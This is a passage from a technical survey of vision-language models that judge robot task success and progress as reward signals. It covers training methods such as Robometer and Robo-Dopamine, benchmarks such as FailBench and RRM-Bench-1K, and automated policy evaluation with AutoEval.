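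A test on a real arm gives more direct evidence. It started with a policy trained by imitation on Bridge data and improved it with DSRL, a reinforcement learning method for policies that turn random noise into actions. DSRL learns which noise to feed the policy and leaves its weights unchanged. A person, RoboReward 8B or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 provided the reward at the end of each execution. Training lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per execution, and each success rate comes from 20 trials.

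| Source of reward | Toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward clearly did better than Gemini on the monkey task, with 10 successes to Gemini's 2. The gap between RoboReward and the human reward is less certain, because a difference between 10 and 15 successes in 20 trials could be due to chance.

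Some of Gemini's mistakes were easy for a person to see. It gave a 5 to an execution in which the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, and a 2 to one in which the drawer opened. When prompted to describe the first video, it wrote that the fingers closed around the handle and pulled.

### Comparing whole executions: Robometer

People can easily tell that a fumbled attempt is worse than a success, even when it is hard to decide whether it deserves a 2 or a 3. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses such comparisons to train a judge on failures that nobody has scored.

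Robometer is a modified Qwen3-VL-4B. In training, it receives an instruction and two videos, each reduced to eight frames so that length gives nothing away. The team inserted an extra token after every frame of the first video and another at the very end. Small output networks read the model's internal state at these tokens. At each frame of the first video, they estimate progress and the probability of success, and at the end, the probability that the first video is better. The token after a frame has access only to the instruction and the frames so far, so Robometer can score an execution while it is still running. The training loss is the sum of three parts:

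$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{prog}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{succ}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$$

**Progress.** In a demonstration with $T$ frames, the target at frame $t$ is simply $t/T$. Robometer divides the range from 0 to 1 into ten bins and predicts a probability $\hat{p}_{t,i}$ for each bin $i$. The target distribution $q_{t,i}$ splits its weight between the two bins nearest to $t/T$, and the loss is the cross-entropy

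$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prog}}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{10}q_{t,i}\log\hat{p}_{t,i}$$

To get a single score, the model averages the bin centres, weighted by their predicted probabilities.

**Success.** The target $s_t$ is 1 at the final frame of a demonstration and 0 before it. With $\hat{s}_t$ as the predicted probability of success,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{succ}}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t\left[s_t\log\hat{s}_t+(1-s_t)\log(1-\hat{s}_t)\right]$$

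The weights $w_t$ make up for the fact that frames showing success are rare.

**Preference.** Let $y$ be 1 if the first video is better and 0 if the second is, and let $\hat{P}$ be the predicted probability that the first is better. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}=-\left[y\log\hat{P}+(1-y)\log(1-\hat{P})\right]$$

If the first video is a demonstration and the second shows the robot dropping the carrot, a prediction of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22 and a prediction of 0.2 gives a loss of 1.61. An unscored failure has no progress target, so Robometer learns from it through this comparison.

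The training program builds pairs of videos in three ways. The first pairs two executions of the same instruction that differ in quality. The second pairs executions of two different instructions but shows the model only one of the instructions, and the video that doesn't match it gets a progress target of 0. The third pairs a demonstration with a copy that runs partly or wholly backwards, with targets that fall as the video reverses.

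The idea of reversing videos comes from *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which cuts a demonstration at a random frame $i$ and appends the preceding $k$ frames in reverse order. If a demonstration has ten frames, with $i=6$ and $k=3$, the judge sees frames 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 5, 4, 3, and the progress targets rise to 0.6 and then fall to 0.3. If the cut comes just after a grasp, the video looks somewhat like a robot grasping a cup and then losing hold of it.

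Zhang and colleagues trained a small judge this way on five demonstrations of each of 20 simulated tasks, plus a selection from Open X-Embodiment. They then had it rank failures, near-successes and successes on new tasks. The rank correlation with the correct order was 0.82 when the training data included reversed videos and 0.56 when it didn't. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of reinforcement learning raised average success over five tasks from 12 to 68 percent. The reward came from both the judge and a person who watched the training and signalled each success.

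Robometer's training set, RBM-1M, has just over a million videos with instructions, from 21 kinds of robot and from people. About 140,000 of the videos come from datasets that include failed attempts, and nearly three-quarters of those come from simulators. Some of the real failure data needed cleaning. In one collection, a VLM had assigned tasks and recorded outcomes without supervision. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues used another VLM to find bad labels in that collection and discarded 45 percent of its executions.

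In successful videos, operators often keep recording after the task is done, so the last frame doesn't reliably mark when the task succeeded. The team watched ten executions from each source to estimate where the task ended, which in one dataset was 70 percent of the way through. If the end point varied too much within a source, they used its videos only for comparisons.

To test the judges, the team recorded failed, mediocre and successful executions at three universities, in scenes new to every judge. They scored the judges' rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Robometer reached 0.64, compared with 0.50 for RoboReward 4B and 0.47 for RoboReward 8B. When Robometer was trained only on RoboReward's much smaller dataset, it reached 0.55, so its advantage comes partly from the method and partly from the data.

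Another experiment added the ingredients one at a time. The table's frame-order column gives the correlation between progress scores and time in successful videos, which is a variant of VOC.

| Training | Frame order | Kendall's tau | Average final score of successes minus failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Plus preferences, without failed executions | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
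| Plus failed executions | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The judge trained only on progress labels orders the frames of successful attempts almost perfectly, but it gives failed attempts nearly the same final score as successful ones. A high VOC is therefore poor evidence that a judge can recognise failure.

Reversed videos helped more than the pairs of better and worse executions. Leaving out the reversed videos lowered tau from 0.64 to 0.48, while leaving out the pairs lowered it to 0.59. Showing the model both videos together also helped. When it instead scored each video separately, with the scores trained using the Bradley–Terry formula, tau was only 0.33.

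The team then used Robometer, without further fine-tuning, in several robot-learning set-ups. In the online trials, DSRL steered a π0 policy on a real arm for 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes. The success rate for moving a bowl from a dish rack to the table rose from 20 to 85 percent with Robometer and to 55 percent with RoboReward 4B. On a two-stage task, putting corn in a pot and then the lid on the pot, it rose from 20 to 70 percent with Robometer and stayed at 20 percent with RoboReward. Each figure comes from 20 trials. The judge also detected when an execution had succeeded, so people only had to reset the scene.

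RoboReward often gave full marks when the robot had moved the wrong object, which ended executions early and reinforced the mistake. Part of the gap may come from the fact that RoboReward was designed to score each execution once, at the end, but here had to score executions as they unfolded.

In another experiment, policies learned from a fixed set of expert and clumsy demonstrations, recorded on a robot absent from RBM-1M. Over two tasks, policies trained with Robometer's rewards had 2.4 times the success rate of those trained with the best alternative. Robometer was also used to search unlabelled recordings of a two-armed robot for 100 clips that matched a given instruction, and the team fine-tuned a policy on them. The average success rate on two tasks was 4.5 times that achieved with the best competing selection method. The competing methods often found clips of the right task, but more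 of those clips showed failed or poor attempts.

The team used sudden drops and stalls in the progress score to detect failures in 100 executions, 70 of which had failed. The F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of failures caught, averaged 0.81 across seven tasks for Robometer, 0.74 for RoboReward 4B and 0.33 for GPT-5 mini.

### Chaining before and after: Robo-Dopamine

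Both RoboReward and Robometer give a score to a video. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, instead train a judge to compare two moments of the same execution. It receives the instruction, images of the start and of the goal, and a "before" and an "after" state, each photographed by several cameras. Its output is a signed number called a hop. If $\Phi$ is progress from 0 to 1, the hop is

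$$H=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\Phi_{\text{after}}-\Phi_{\text{before}}}{1-\Phi_{\text{before}}} & \text{if progress rose or stayed the same}\\[2ex]\dfrac{\Phi_{\text{after}}-\Phi_{\text{before}}}{\Phi_{\text{before}}} & \text{if progress fell}\end{cases}$$

A positive hop gives the share of the remaining distance that the robot has covered. A negative hop gives the share of earlier progress that it has lost. To turn a series of hops into a progress curve, the program applies the formula in reverse, starting from 0. In this invented example, the robot brings the carrot to the bowl and then drops it:

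| State | Hop | Calculation | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrot on the table | – | – | 0 |
| Gripper holding the carrot | +0.4 | 0 + 1.00 × 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Carrot above the bowl | +0.5 | 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Carrot back on the table | −0.8 | 0.70 − 0.70 × 0.8 | 0.14 |

The result stays between 0 and 1 no matter how many hops the program chains. If the judge predicted plain differences instead, a few overestimates could push the total to 1.2.

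Errors can still accumulate within that range. If the arm stands still but the judge outputs a hop of 0.02 at every step, the chained estimate reaches $1-0.98^{50}\approx 0.64$ after 50 steps. Tan and colleagues therefore average the chained estimate with two others, one from comparing the start directly with the present and one from comparing the goal with the present. On three real tasks, policies trained with the average succeeded 85 percent of the time, compared with between 62.5 and 70 percent for policies trained with only one of the three estimates.

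The training labels depend less directly on elapsed time than Robometer's do. People marked the key moments that divide each demonstration into subtasks, and every subtask received an equal share of progress. If a demonstration consists of ten seconds of grasping and two seconds of placing, each counts for half. The team derived 35 million pairs of states from about 3,400 hours of video of robots, simulations and people.

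Robo-Dopamine correctly classified 92.8 percent of 180 real executions of three tasks, split equally among successes, partial successes and failures. GPT-5 reached 83.9 percent and often mistook near-misses for successes. Robo-Dopamine also reached 83.9 percent with a single camera view, so its lead depended on the extra cameras, which show objects that the robot's hand hides from one angle.

Policies trained with its rewards averaged 95.2 percent success across eight real tasks after about 150 attempts, or roughly an hour of robot time. A comparison method with sparse rewards reached 68 percent. This took more preparation than the RoboReward and Robometer trials. The team first fine-tuned the judge on one human demonstration of each task, and the method needs an image of the goal. Without that fine-tuning, average success on a three-task subset fell from 85 to 63.2 percent, because the judge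 sometimes rewarded poor actions and penalised good ones.

The demonstrations still contained few examples of what can go wrong. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) creates failures by editing the frames of successful executions. An edit can swap in the wrong object, empty the gripper or leave it closed when it should have opened. The edited state gets a negative progress value whose size depends on how far into the task the edit comes. If the carrot vanishes from the gripper at progress 0.6, the new label is −0.6. The scale now extends down to −1, so the hop from the original frame to the edited one is $-1.2/1.6=-0.75$.

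Other edits change the background, cover part of the view or add irrelevant objects, but leave the progress label unchanged. The judge also receives earlier frames, because two identical images can belong to different stages of a task. A policy trained with the new judge succeeded in 71 of 80 real insertion attempts.

### What the labels leave out

Labels based on time rise whether or not the robot makes progress, so a judge trained on them may give a policy credit for every retry of the same grasp. In *ProcVLM*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2026) try to remove this dependence on time. They use a large VLM to divide 400,000 executions into subtasks, then give each subtask a roughly equal share of progress, with somewhat more for longer ones. Within a subtask, the label rises in proportion to how much the image changes, so it hardly moves while the arm waits.

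Image change is also a flawed measure of progress, because an arm sweeping past the camera changes far more of the picture than a finger pressing a button. On familiar datasets, Feng and colleagues report a VOC of 0.81 for their model and 0.55 for the best general-purpose VLM. But a model can also get a high VOC just by predicting more progress in later frames, so this result cannot show whether the new labels solved the problem.

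Reversed videos can teach a judge that progress can fall, but they don't show what happens in an accident. A pick-up played backwards shows the arm lowering the carrot to exactly where it came from and opening the gripper. When a robot drops a carrot, the arm stays in the air and the carrot lands somewhere new, perhaps out of view behind the bowl. Reversing demonstrations therefore produces no examples of real drops, which the judge will have to score in use. Zhang and colleagues accept that some reversed sequences are physically impossible and argue that this does no harm because those sequences never occur in use, but their argument does not address the missing drops.

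Clipped videos have a similar gap. They teach a judge to tell finished tasks from unfinished ones, but each video ends with a competent arm in mid-movement rather than a stuck one. Relabelled instructions force the judge to check which object and destination the user named. But the video still shows a robot skilfully completing some task, so the judge may keep treating fluent movement as a sign of success.

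Edited images can show failures such as an empty gripper or the wrong vegetable, but only if somebody thought of those failures in advance. The judge may also learn to detect traces of the editing software instead of the failure. The harmless edits in Robo-Dopamine 2.0 should reduce this risk, because they may leave similar traces but keep their positive labels.

Comparisons let a judge learn from real failures without a score for each one. The judge learns that one attempt was worse than another, but not what went wrong or how much it mattered. None of these labels includes anything the camera missed. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues note that their model has no information about contact forces or grasp stability until the effects become visible. A carrot that is about to slip from the robot's grip can look the same as one the robot holds securely.

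## How accurate the judges are

Most accuracy figures come from the teams that built the judges, who usually tested them on recordings similar to the judges' training data. In the second half of 2026, other groups tested many of the same judges on recordings from a wider range of laboratories. The judges were fairly good at ranking finished attempts, less reliable at determining whether a single attempt had succeeded, and poor at detecting when a robot undid its own progress.

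### Verdicts on finished attempts

Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026), in *FailBench*, asked 13 judges whether each of 2,197 robot attempts had succeeded. The attempts, 1,176 of which are failures, come from 14 public sources, two of them simulated. The labels come from the people who collected the recordings. The FailBench team checked about a quarter of the attempts by hand and replaced any whose label was wrong or ambiguous. Three-quarters of the failures happened naturally, while a policy or a person was controlling the robot. Most of the others were staged by an operator or made from recordings of successful attempts.

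The team calculated balanced accuracy for each source and averaged the results, so every source counts equally. The average excludes one source that contains only failures. Gemini 3 Flash came first with 0.77, misjudging about one attempt in four. The open model Gemma-4-31B reached 0.75 and GPT-4o reached 0.69. A majority vote among the three strongest judges scored 0.78 and cost about three times as much as a single judge.

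These averages hide large differences between sources. Gemini scored 0.90 on one set of staged failures but 0.60 on REASSEMBLE, in which people steer an arm to fit parts onto a standard task board. No judge scored higher on REASSEMBLE, and the average was 0.52. A fully seated peg may differ from a partly seated one by only a few dozen pixels in an image of the whole workspace. Navasardyan and colleagues read a sample of the errors and concluded that judges usually notice when a robot handles the wrong object but miss most grasps that slip or close on nothing. They didn't label every failure by type, so this is an impression.

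Gemma writes out its reasoning, which shows how some of its mistakes arise. It often identified the doubtful point and then assumed success. When a robot failed to stack objects, Gemma wrote: "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." It counted a bolt as inserted although the robot had only carried it to the hole and turned it halfway. In another video, an apple fell from the gripper and the bowl stayed empty, but Gemma reported seeing the apple in the bowl. Its reasoning averaged 1,868 characters for wrong answers and 1,464 for correct ones, so too little reasoning doesn't explain the mistakes.

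### Ranking attempts at the same task

Liang and colleagues built a benchmark for their survey, RRM-Bench-1K, and used it to test how well judges rank attempts, along with several other abilities. Its 1,117 videos show five kinds of real robot attempting 52 tasks, controlled by learned policies, so all the failures occurred naturally. Each video shows one camera's view, and one execution can supply several videos.

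The labels record which parts of the task are complete at each moment. For every task, the team listed the conditions in the instruction and decided when the robot keeps credit for meeting each one. The robot loses credit for an object that has to stay in place if it knocks the object away, but it keeps credit for an action such as pressing a button after it moves on. Annotators then went through each execution frame by frame and marked completions, failed attempts and losses, and a program turned these marks into a score over time.

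Suppose the instruction is to put a carrot and a potato in a bowl, and each counts for half. The score rises to 0.5 and then to 1 as the robot places them. If the robot then tips the bowl and the carrot rolls out, the score returns to 0.5. A label that added up completed actions would stay at 1. In the benchmark, the two labelling methods give different final scores for more than a third of the executions.

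The team also marked whether each camera view shows enough to judge the task. From all these labels it assembled four sets of difficult cases:

| Set | Example | What a good judge should do |
|---|---|---|
| Motion without effect | The robot wipes the table with an empty gripper | Score it below an execution that removed the stain |
| Broken constraint | The robot puts an object in the wrong place or skips a step | Score it below an execution that followed the instruction |
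| Achievement later lost | The robot places an object and then knocks it off | Lower the score when the loss happens |
| Decisive view hidden | The camera doesn't show whether the object is in place | Decline to answer, or report more uncertainty |

Liang and colleagues ran 27 judges on the benchmark. Nineteen come from 14 published methods for judging robots, seven are proprietary VLMs, and one, Jev 1.14, returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers.

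The best judges rank whole executions well. GPT-6.1 Sol, Jev 1.14 and Flora-Rewarder (a trained judge with 27 billion parameters) each gave the highest final score to the most complete attempt in at least three-quarters of the tasks, whereas a random pick would be right less than half the time. Ranking can also help clean a dataset. When GPT-6.1 Sol, Robometer or RoboReward ranked all the executions, the share of full successes in the top tenth was about twice the share overall.

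The judges differ more clearly on the failures in the first two sets of difficult cases. Liang and colleagues counted how many of these failures each judge scored at least as high as a typical success at the same task. Flora-Rewarder, GPT-6.1 Sol and Robometer scored few of them that high, while TOPReward and two judges from the VLAC family did so for at least half. The team chose these failures because they were deceptive, so a random sample of attempts would produce fewer such errors.

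### Why robot-specific training helps in some tests and not in others

The training studies described earlier found that fine-tuning on robot data made a VLM a better judge. Navasardyan and colleagues found the opposite. All five fine-tuned judges in their test scored below the general-purpose models they started from, though two of the differences are negligible:

| Fine-tuned judge | Balanced accuracy | Starting model | Balanced accuracy |
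|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | InternVL3-8B | 0.629 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.619 | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.675 |
| ViFailback 8B | 0.587 | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC 7B | 0.514 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.555 |
| FailSense 3B | 0.503 | PaliGemma2-3B | 0.506 |

Familiarity with the test data explains part of the disagreement. Two of the 14 sources come from Guardian's developers, and Guardian beats its starting model on both. Without those two sources, Guardian's average falls to 0.596, compared with 0.639 for the starting model. The MiniGPT-4 judge from 2024 also did well only when it had trained on the task.

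Familiarity doesn't explain RoboReward's result. It had the lowest error on its developers' benchmark, but on the sample of that benchmark in FailBench its balanced accuracy was 0.71, compared with 0.86 for Gemini 3 Flash. The two tests measure different things. Giving a success a 4 is a small error on RoboReward's five-point scale, but it is a false negative if only a 5 counts as success. RoboReward's mistakes in FailBench overlap heavily with those of RoboFAC, which calls almost everything a failure, so RoboReward probably rejected many successes. A badly placed cut-off would not affect how it ranks attempts, which would fit its good results at picking out successes in RRM-Bench-1K.

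Some published scores were also less impressive than they looked. RoboFAC's reported accuracy was 80.6 percent on a test set in which 79.7 percent of the attempts were failures, so labeling every attempt a failure would have scored almost as well. On 30 failures and 30 successes from the same source, RoboFAC labeled all 30 failures correctly but also labeled 28 of the successes as failures, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.53.

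Staged and artificial failures seem somewhat easier to judge than natural ones. Across the sources that Navasardyan and colleagues report, Gemini 3 Flash's scores average 0.74 on natural failures and about 0.80 on the others, while Gemma's average 0.72 and 0.81. But Gemini's scores on natural failures alone range from 0.60 to 0.89, so the origin of a failure matters less than what has to be visible on camera.

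The comparison also depends on which general-purpose models are included, and these have improved since the RoboReward comparison. Liang and colleagues measured how well judges' final scores agree with the true completion of each attempt, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Robometer, with 4 billion parameters, reached 0.47, while TOPReward, which involves no fine-tuning, reached 0.08 with an 8-billion-parameter model. Training on robot data therefore probably helps small open models rank attempts, though the two methods also differ in other ways. Five of the seven proprietary VLMs beat Robometer, led by GPT-6.1 Sol at 0.70 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 0.65. Flora-Rewarder, a larger trained judge, reached 0.57, which suggests that such judges can match some of the proprietary models. FailBench included none of these newer proprietary models, so its best score of 0.77 may underestimate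 what current judges can do.

### Noticing lost progress

A judge that supplies a dense reward has to recognise setbacks as they happen. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) introduced a benchmark for this, RoboPulse++, in which a judge must tell whether progress rises or falls over a short interval. Liang and colleagues used the same test for RRM-Bench-1K. They sampled each video once per second and scored every step at which the true progress changed.

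No judge detected falls reliably. The best F1 score was 0.37, from GPT-6.1 Sol. Of the falls it reported, 74 percent were real, but it detected only 24 percent of all falls. VLAC-Cut, the best of the trained judges with a single camera, scored 0.27, and RoboReward 4B scored 0.07.

Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this weakness, because about nine in ten changes are rises. Averaging the F1 scores for rises and falls gives them equal weight, but even on that measure, a program that always answers "rising" beats half of the trained judges that use one camera.

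The judges make different kinds of errors. RoboReward's five grades are too coarse to register most changes, and its score stayed the same at about three-quarters of the steps. Most trained judges' scores fluctuate. The median judge's score fell at a quarter of the steps where the robot was making progress, so training a policy on such a score would penalize many good actions. Larger versions of the same judge weren't noticeably better. RynnValue, for example, scored 0.24 on falls with both 4 and 8 billion parameters.

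Detection also depends on what caused the setback. General-purpose VLMs detected dropped objects much more often than would be expected by chance, given how often they report falls in progress overall. For objects placed in the wrong destination, they barely exceeded that chance rate. A drop looks like a setback in any task, but a wrong placement looks like progress unless the judge checks it against the instruction. Robometer was among the trained judges that responded most clearly to wrong placements, but none of those judges detected more than half of them.

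In one video, a robot returning books to a shelf knocks the shelf over after 19.6 seconds, and the true score drops to zero. Liang and colleagues plotted the scores that nine judges gave this video. Five judges lowered their scores when the shelf fell, but two trained judges, VLAC-Cut and PRIMO-R1, ended with higher scores than before. VLAC-Cut missed the collapse although it has the best overall record on falls among trained single-camera judges.

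Value-order correlation can't reveal any of this. One of Liang and colleagues' controls, a clock that doesn't use the video, had a correlation of 1.000, higher than every judge's, although it detected no falls and couldn't rank attempts. RoboReward 4B had a correlation of 0.81 and caught 4 percent of the falls. On executions that lost progress or ended unfinished, the scores of nearly two-thirds of the judges usually followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task.

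### Mistakes followed by recovery

A robot that drops an object may pick it up again, so a useful judge has to raise its score after a recovery as well as lower it after a mistake. In *RoboValue*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) had people steer robots through the same initial mistake and then either carry on without correcting it, correct it, or try to correct it and fail. All three versions may contain similar movements, so a judge has to look at the result to tell them apart. The full test set has 2,792 recordings of 35 tasks, 15 of them simulated.

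Judges that tracked forward progress well could still respond poorly to setbacks, and even strong judges had trouble recognising when a recovery had worked. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a judge's score rises again after a failed correction. A policy trained on that score could learn to make corrective movements that don't fix the mistake. In the same benchmark, robots also complete subtasks in different valid orders, and judges often gave the same subtask different credit depending on the order.

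*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides ReSTEP, a larger dataset that covers a narrower range of tasks. It contains 3,156 executions, or almost 16 hours, of a two-armed robot handling parcels and scanning medicine bottles. Annotators marked the stages of each task and the exact frames of errors such as an empty grasp or a dropped object. Every execution ends in success, so the robot recovers from every mistake in the dataset.

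A formula turns these marks into a progress curve. Each stage covers a fixed part of the scale from 0 to 1, and progress within it normally rises at a constant rate $\alpha$ per frame. During a mistake that lasts $L$ frames and begins at progress $v$, the curve falls by

$$\beta=\min\left(\alpha,\frac{v}{L}\right)$$

per frame. It then rises more steeply, so that it reaches the end of the stage on time. Suppose a stage runs from 0.25 to 0.50 over 100 frames, which makes $\alpha=0.0025$. If the robot makes a mistake from frame 40 to frame 60, the curve falls from 0.35 to 0.30 and then climbs at 0.005 per frame, twice the normal rate.

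The curve falls further the longer a mistake lasts, regardless of how much damage the mistake does. A bottle that slips from the gripper in three frames barely lowers the curve, even if the robot has to start the stage again. RRM-Bench-1K would remove the credit for whatever progress the robot had lost. Wang and colleagues describe their curve as a proxy for setbacks and recovery, and other researchers can build different curves from the same marks.

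The team also trained its own judge, REMORA, which keeps a memory of earlier frames and estimates a probability for each level of progress. REMORA follows one likely level from frame to frame, because averaging two possible stages could give a value that fits neither. It tracked progress more accurately than SARM, an earlier judge that also uses stages, on both tasks. The parcel result gives little evidence about mistakes, because the parcel recordings contain only 18 marked mistakes, covering 461 frames, while the bottle recordings contain 400, covering about 22,000. The team trained REMORA on these tasks, so its results don't show how a general judge would handle mistakes in an unfamiliar one.

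### Two frames or the whole video

Some judges, such as Robo-Dopamine, compare two moments of an execution, while others, such as Robometer, process a longer series of frames. A general-purpose VLM can do either, and Liang and colleagues tested each of their seven VLMs with both types of query. A pair query consists of two frames and a question about the change between them. A sequence query contains frames from the whole video in order. The table gives the results for detecting falls with three of the models.

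| Model | Query | Reported falls that were real | Real falls that it caught | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Pair | 33% | 36% | 0.34 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Sequence | 74% | 24% | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Pair | 26% | 33% | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Sequence | 70% | 24% | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Pair | 29% | 38% | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Sequence | 69% | 20% | 0.31 |

Pair queries and sequence queries give similar F1 scores but very different mistakes. In 1,000 changes, of which about 100 are falls, GPT-6.1 Sol would catch about 36 of the falls with pair queries and raise about 73 false alarms. With a sequence query, it would catch 24 and raise about 9. All seven models caught more falls with pair queries but also raised more false alarms.

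A likely reason is that two frames make any local change stand out, including an arm that moves back to get a better grip. A model given the whole video can see that the movement led to a successful grasp, but it also tends to overlook real setbacks. Sequence queries also often left the score unchanged. GPT-6.1 Sol recognised 92 percent of the rises with pair queries and 60 percent with a sequence query. Sequence queries use later frames to score earlier ones, so these scores would not be available while the robot is still moving.

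The query style affects accuracy enough to change a ranking of judges. Gemini 3.8 Flash's F1 score, averaged over rises and falls, was 0.53 with shuffled frames, 0.56 with ordered frames and 0.62 with pairs. Even Jev 1.14, which chooses from fixed answers, gave consistent answers across query styles for only about two-thirds of the changes. An accuracy figure for "Gemini" or "GPT" is therefore incomplete without the query used.

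### What the camera shows

More than a third of the camera views in RRM-Bench-1K don't show everything a judge needs. Liang and colleagues compared these views with clear views of the same moments. Nearly every judge was less accurate with the worse views. RynnValue 8B lost the most accuracy among the trained judges, with its average F1 over rises and falls dropping from 0.57 to 0.44. The same score dropped from 0.56 to 0.49 for GPT-6.1 Sol with a sequence query.

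None of the 27 judges, as tested, had a way to report that the images didn't show the answer. When a view showed nothing relevant to the task, most judges that compare pairs of frames still reported progress. VLMs with sequence queries kept their scores almost constant, which is more sensible, but a stalled robot would get similar scores, so users can't tell it from a blocked camera.

More cameras help if the judge processes each view separately. The 4-billion-parameter version of Robo-Dopamine 2.0 raised its F1 score for falls from 0.24 to 0.32 when given up to three views. For judges of this type, a poor main view plus two others gave better results than a clear view alone. Flora-Rewarder, which received the views tiled into one image, did not improve. Swapping the main camera still changed more answers than running the same query again.

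A judge given several camera views can still fail to combine them correctly. In one FailBench attempt, the gripper never closes on the grapes. They seem to be between its fingers from one camera, but two other cameras show them on the table. Gemma received all three views and answered that the robot had succeeded.

Sometimes the decisive detail is visible but too small for the model to judge reliably. Navasardyan and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash look at four frames and mark the area that would show whether the robot had succeeded, then judge the video again with fixed camera views cropped to that area. Average balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. The gain reached 11 points on one simulated source, while accuracy fell on several others. On the REASSEMBLE assembly tasks, which were the hardest cases, balanced accuracy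 rose only from 0.57 to 0.59.

### Rewording the instruction

"Put the carrot in the bowl" and "the carrot should end up in the bowl" ask for the same result, so a judge should give the same video the same score under both. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges do this, using 2,390 real-robot recordings and 21,673 checked paraphrases, about nine per recording. The paraphrases replace words, change the sentence structure, or switch between describing the action and the goal.

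General-purpose VLMs often gave substantially different progress scores when the instruction was reworded, and some verdicts on identical behaviour flipped between failure and success. Both proprietary and open models had this problem. The instability grew as the wording moved further from the original, and neither larger models nor explicit reasoning reliably reduced it. In reinforcement learning, a policy could therefore receive a reward or a penalty for the same movement depending on how the instruction was worded. In *GridWM-Judge*, a related benchmark that uses simple grid worlds instead of robots, verdicts also changed with harmless differences in wording, in the order of the evidence or in how the images were drawn.

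In the test by Jeung and colleagues, judges trained on robot data were much more stable under rewording than general-purpose models. This is an advantage, but a judge can be stable without being accurate. For example, a judge that calls every attempt a failure, as RoboFAC nearly does, is almost perfectly stable.

Some changes to an instruction should change the score. If a robot has put away the carrot but not the potato, it has finished "put away the carrot" but is only partway through "put away the vegetables". Liang and colleagues gave judges both types of instruction for the same moment of a video. VLMs with sequence queries gave a higher score for the narrower instruction in most cases. The Robo-Dopamine judges and VLAC-Cut did so in fewer than half of cases, which suggests their scores depend more on how the robot moves than on what the user asked for.

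## Measuring robot policies with a model judge

A judge that scores one in four robot attempts incorrectly may still be good enough to compare policies, because an evaluation averages over many attempts and no policy trains on the verdicts. But the comparison can fail if the judge makes different mistakes on different policies.

### Why testing a robot takes so long

Comparing OpenVLA with its rivals took more than 2,500 trials at three institutions and over 100 hours of human work, according to *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025). After every trial, somebody had to record the result and put the objects back. A humanoid that works in many homes needs even more testing. At the robot company 1X, one round of training can produce dozens of candidate policies. Ho, Monas and colleagues estimate in *1X World Model* that a full evaluation takes days to weeks per policy.

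The numbers are large because success rates are noisy. If a policy succeeds half the time, 50 attempts measure its success rate only to within about 14 percentage points, at 95 percent confidence. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between a 50 percent policy and a 60 percent policy, an evaluator needs roughly 385 attempts with each. At two minutes per attempt, comparing the two policies on a single task takes someone about 26 hours.

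### Automatic trials on a real robot

AutoEval keeps the real robot but automates the person's work. It repeats this loop:

1. The policy attempts the task for a fixed number of steps.
2. A success classifier labels the final camera image.
3. A separate reset policy returns the objects to a starting position.
4. Another classifier checks the reset. If repeated resets fail, the system sends a message to a person on call.

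Zhou and colleagues train a success classifier and a reset policy for each scene. For the classifier, an operator steers the robot for less than ten minutes to collect about 1,000 images of success and failure. The team then fine-tunes PaliGemma, an open VLM, on them to answer a question such as "Is the drawer open?" The reset policy is a general robot policy fine-tuned on about 100 demonstrations. Setting up a new scene takes one to three hours of human work.

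The team tested six policies on five tasks involving a drawer, a plastic eggplant and a cloth, with 50 attempts per policy and task. They compared the results with human-run evaluations using two measures. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of success rates follow a straight line. Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how serious the ranking errors are. Each policy is compared with the policies that the automatic evaluation ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and the largest difference in true success rate is recorded. MMRV is the average of these differences over all policies. For example, if there were only two policies, with true success rates of 50 and 60 percent, ranking them in the wrong order would give an MMRV of 0.10.

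AutoEval's average correlation was 0.942 and its average MMRV was 0.015. SIMPLER, the simulated test suite, was less reliable. One policy did very badly when putting the eggplant in the sink in SIMPLER but often succeeded on the real robot.

In a 24-hour run, AutoEval completed about 850 attempts and needed human help three times. Zhou and colleagues estimate that the run took 3 minutes of human work instead of 16 hours. After about eight hours of continuous use, the motors overheated and the measured success rate drifted, so the robot now pauses for 20 minutes every six hours.

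A close check of 50 eggplant attempts found three errors, all false positives linked to failed resets. If the eggplant is still in the sink when an attempt begins, a classifier that uses only the final image will count the attempt as a success even if the policy does nothing. This should be preventable by requiring the classifier to answer "no" at the start and "yes" at the end, as Du and colleagues did with Flamingo.

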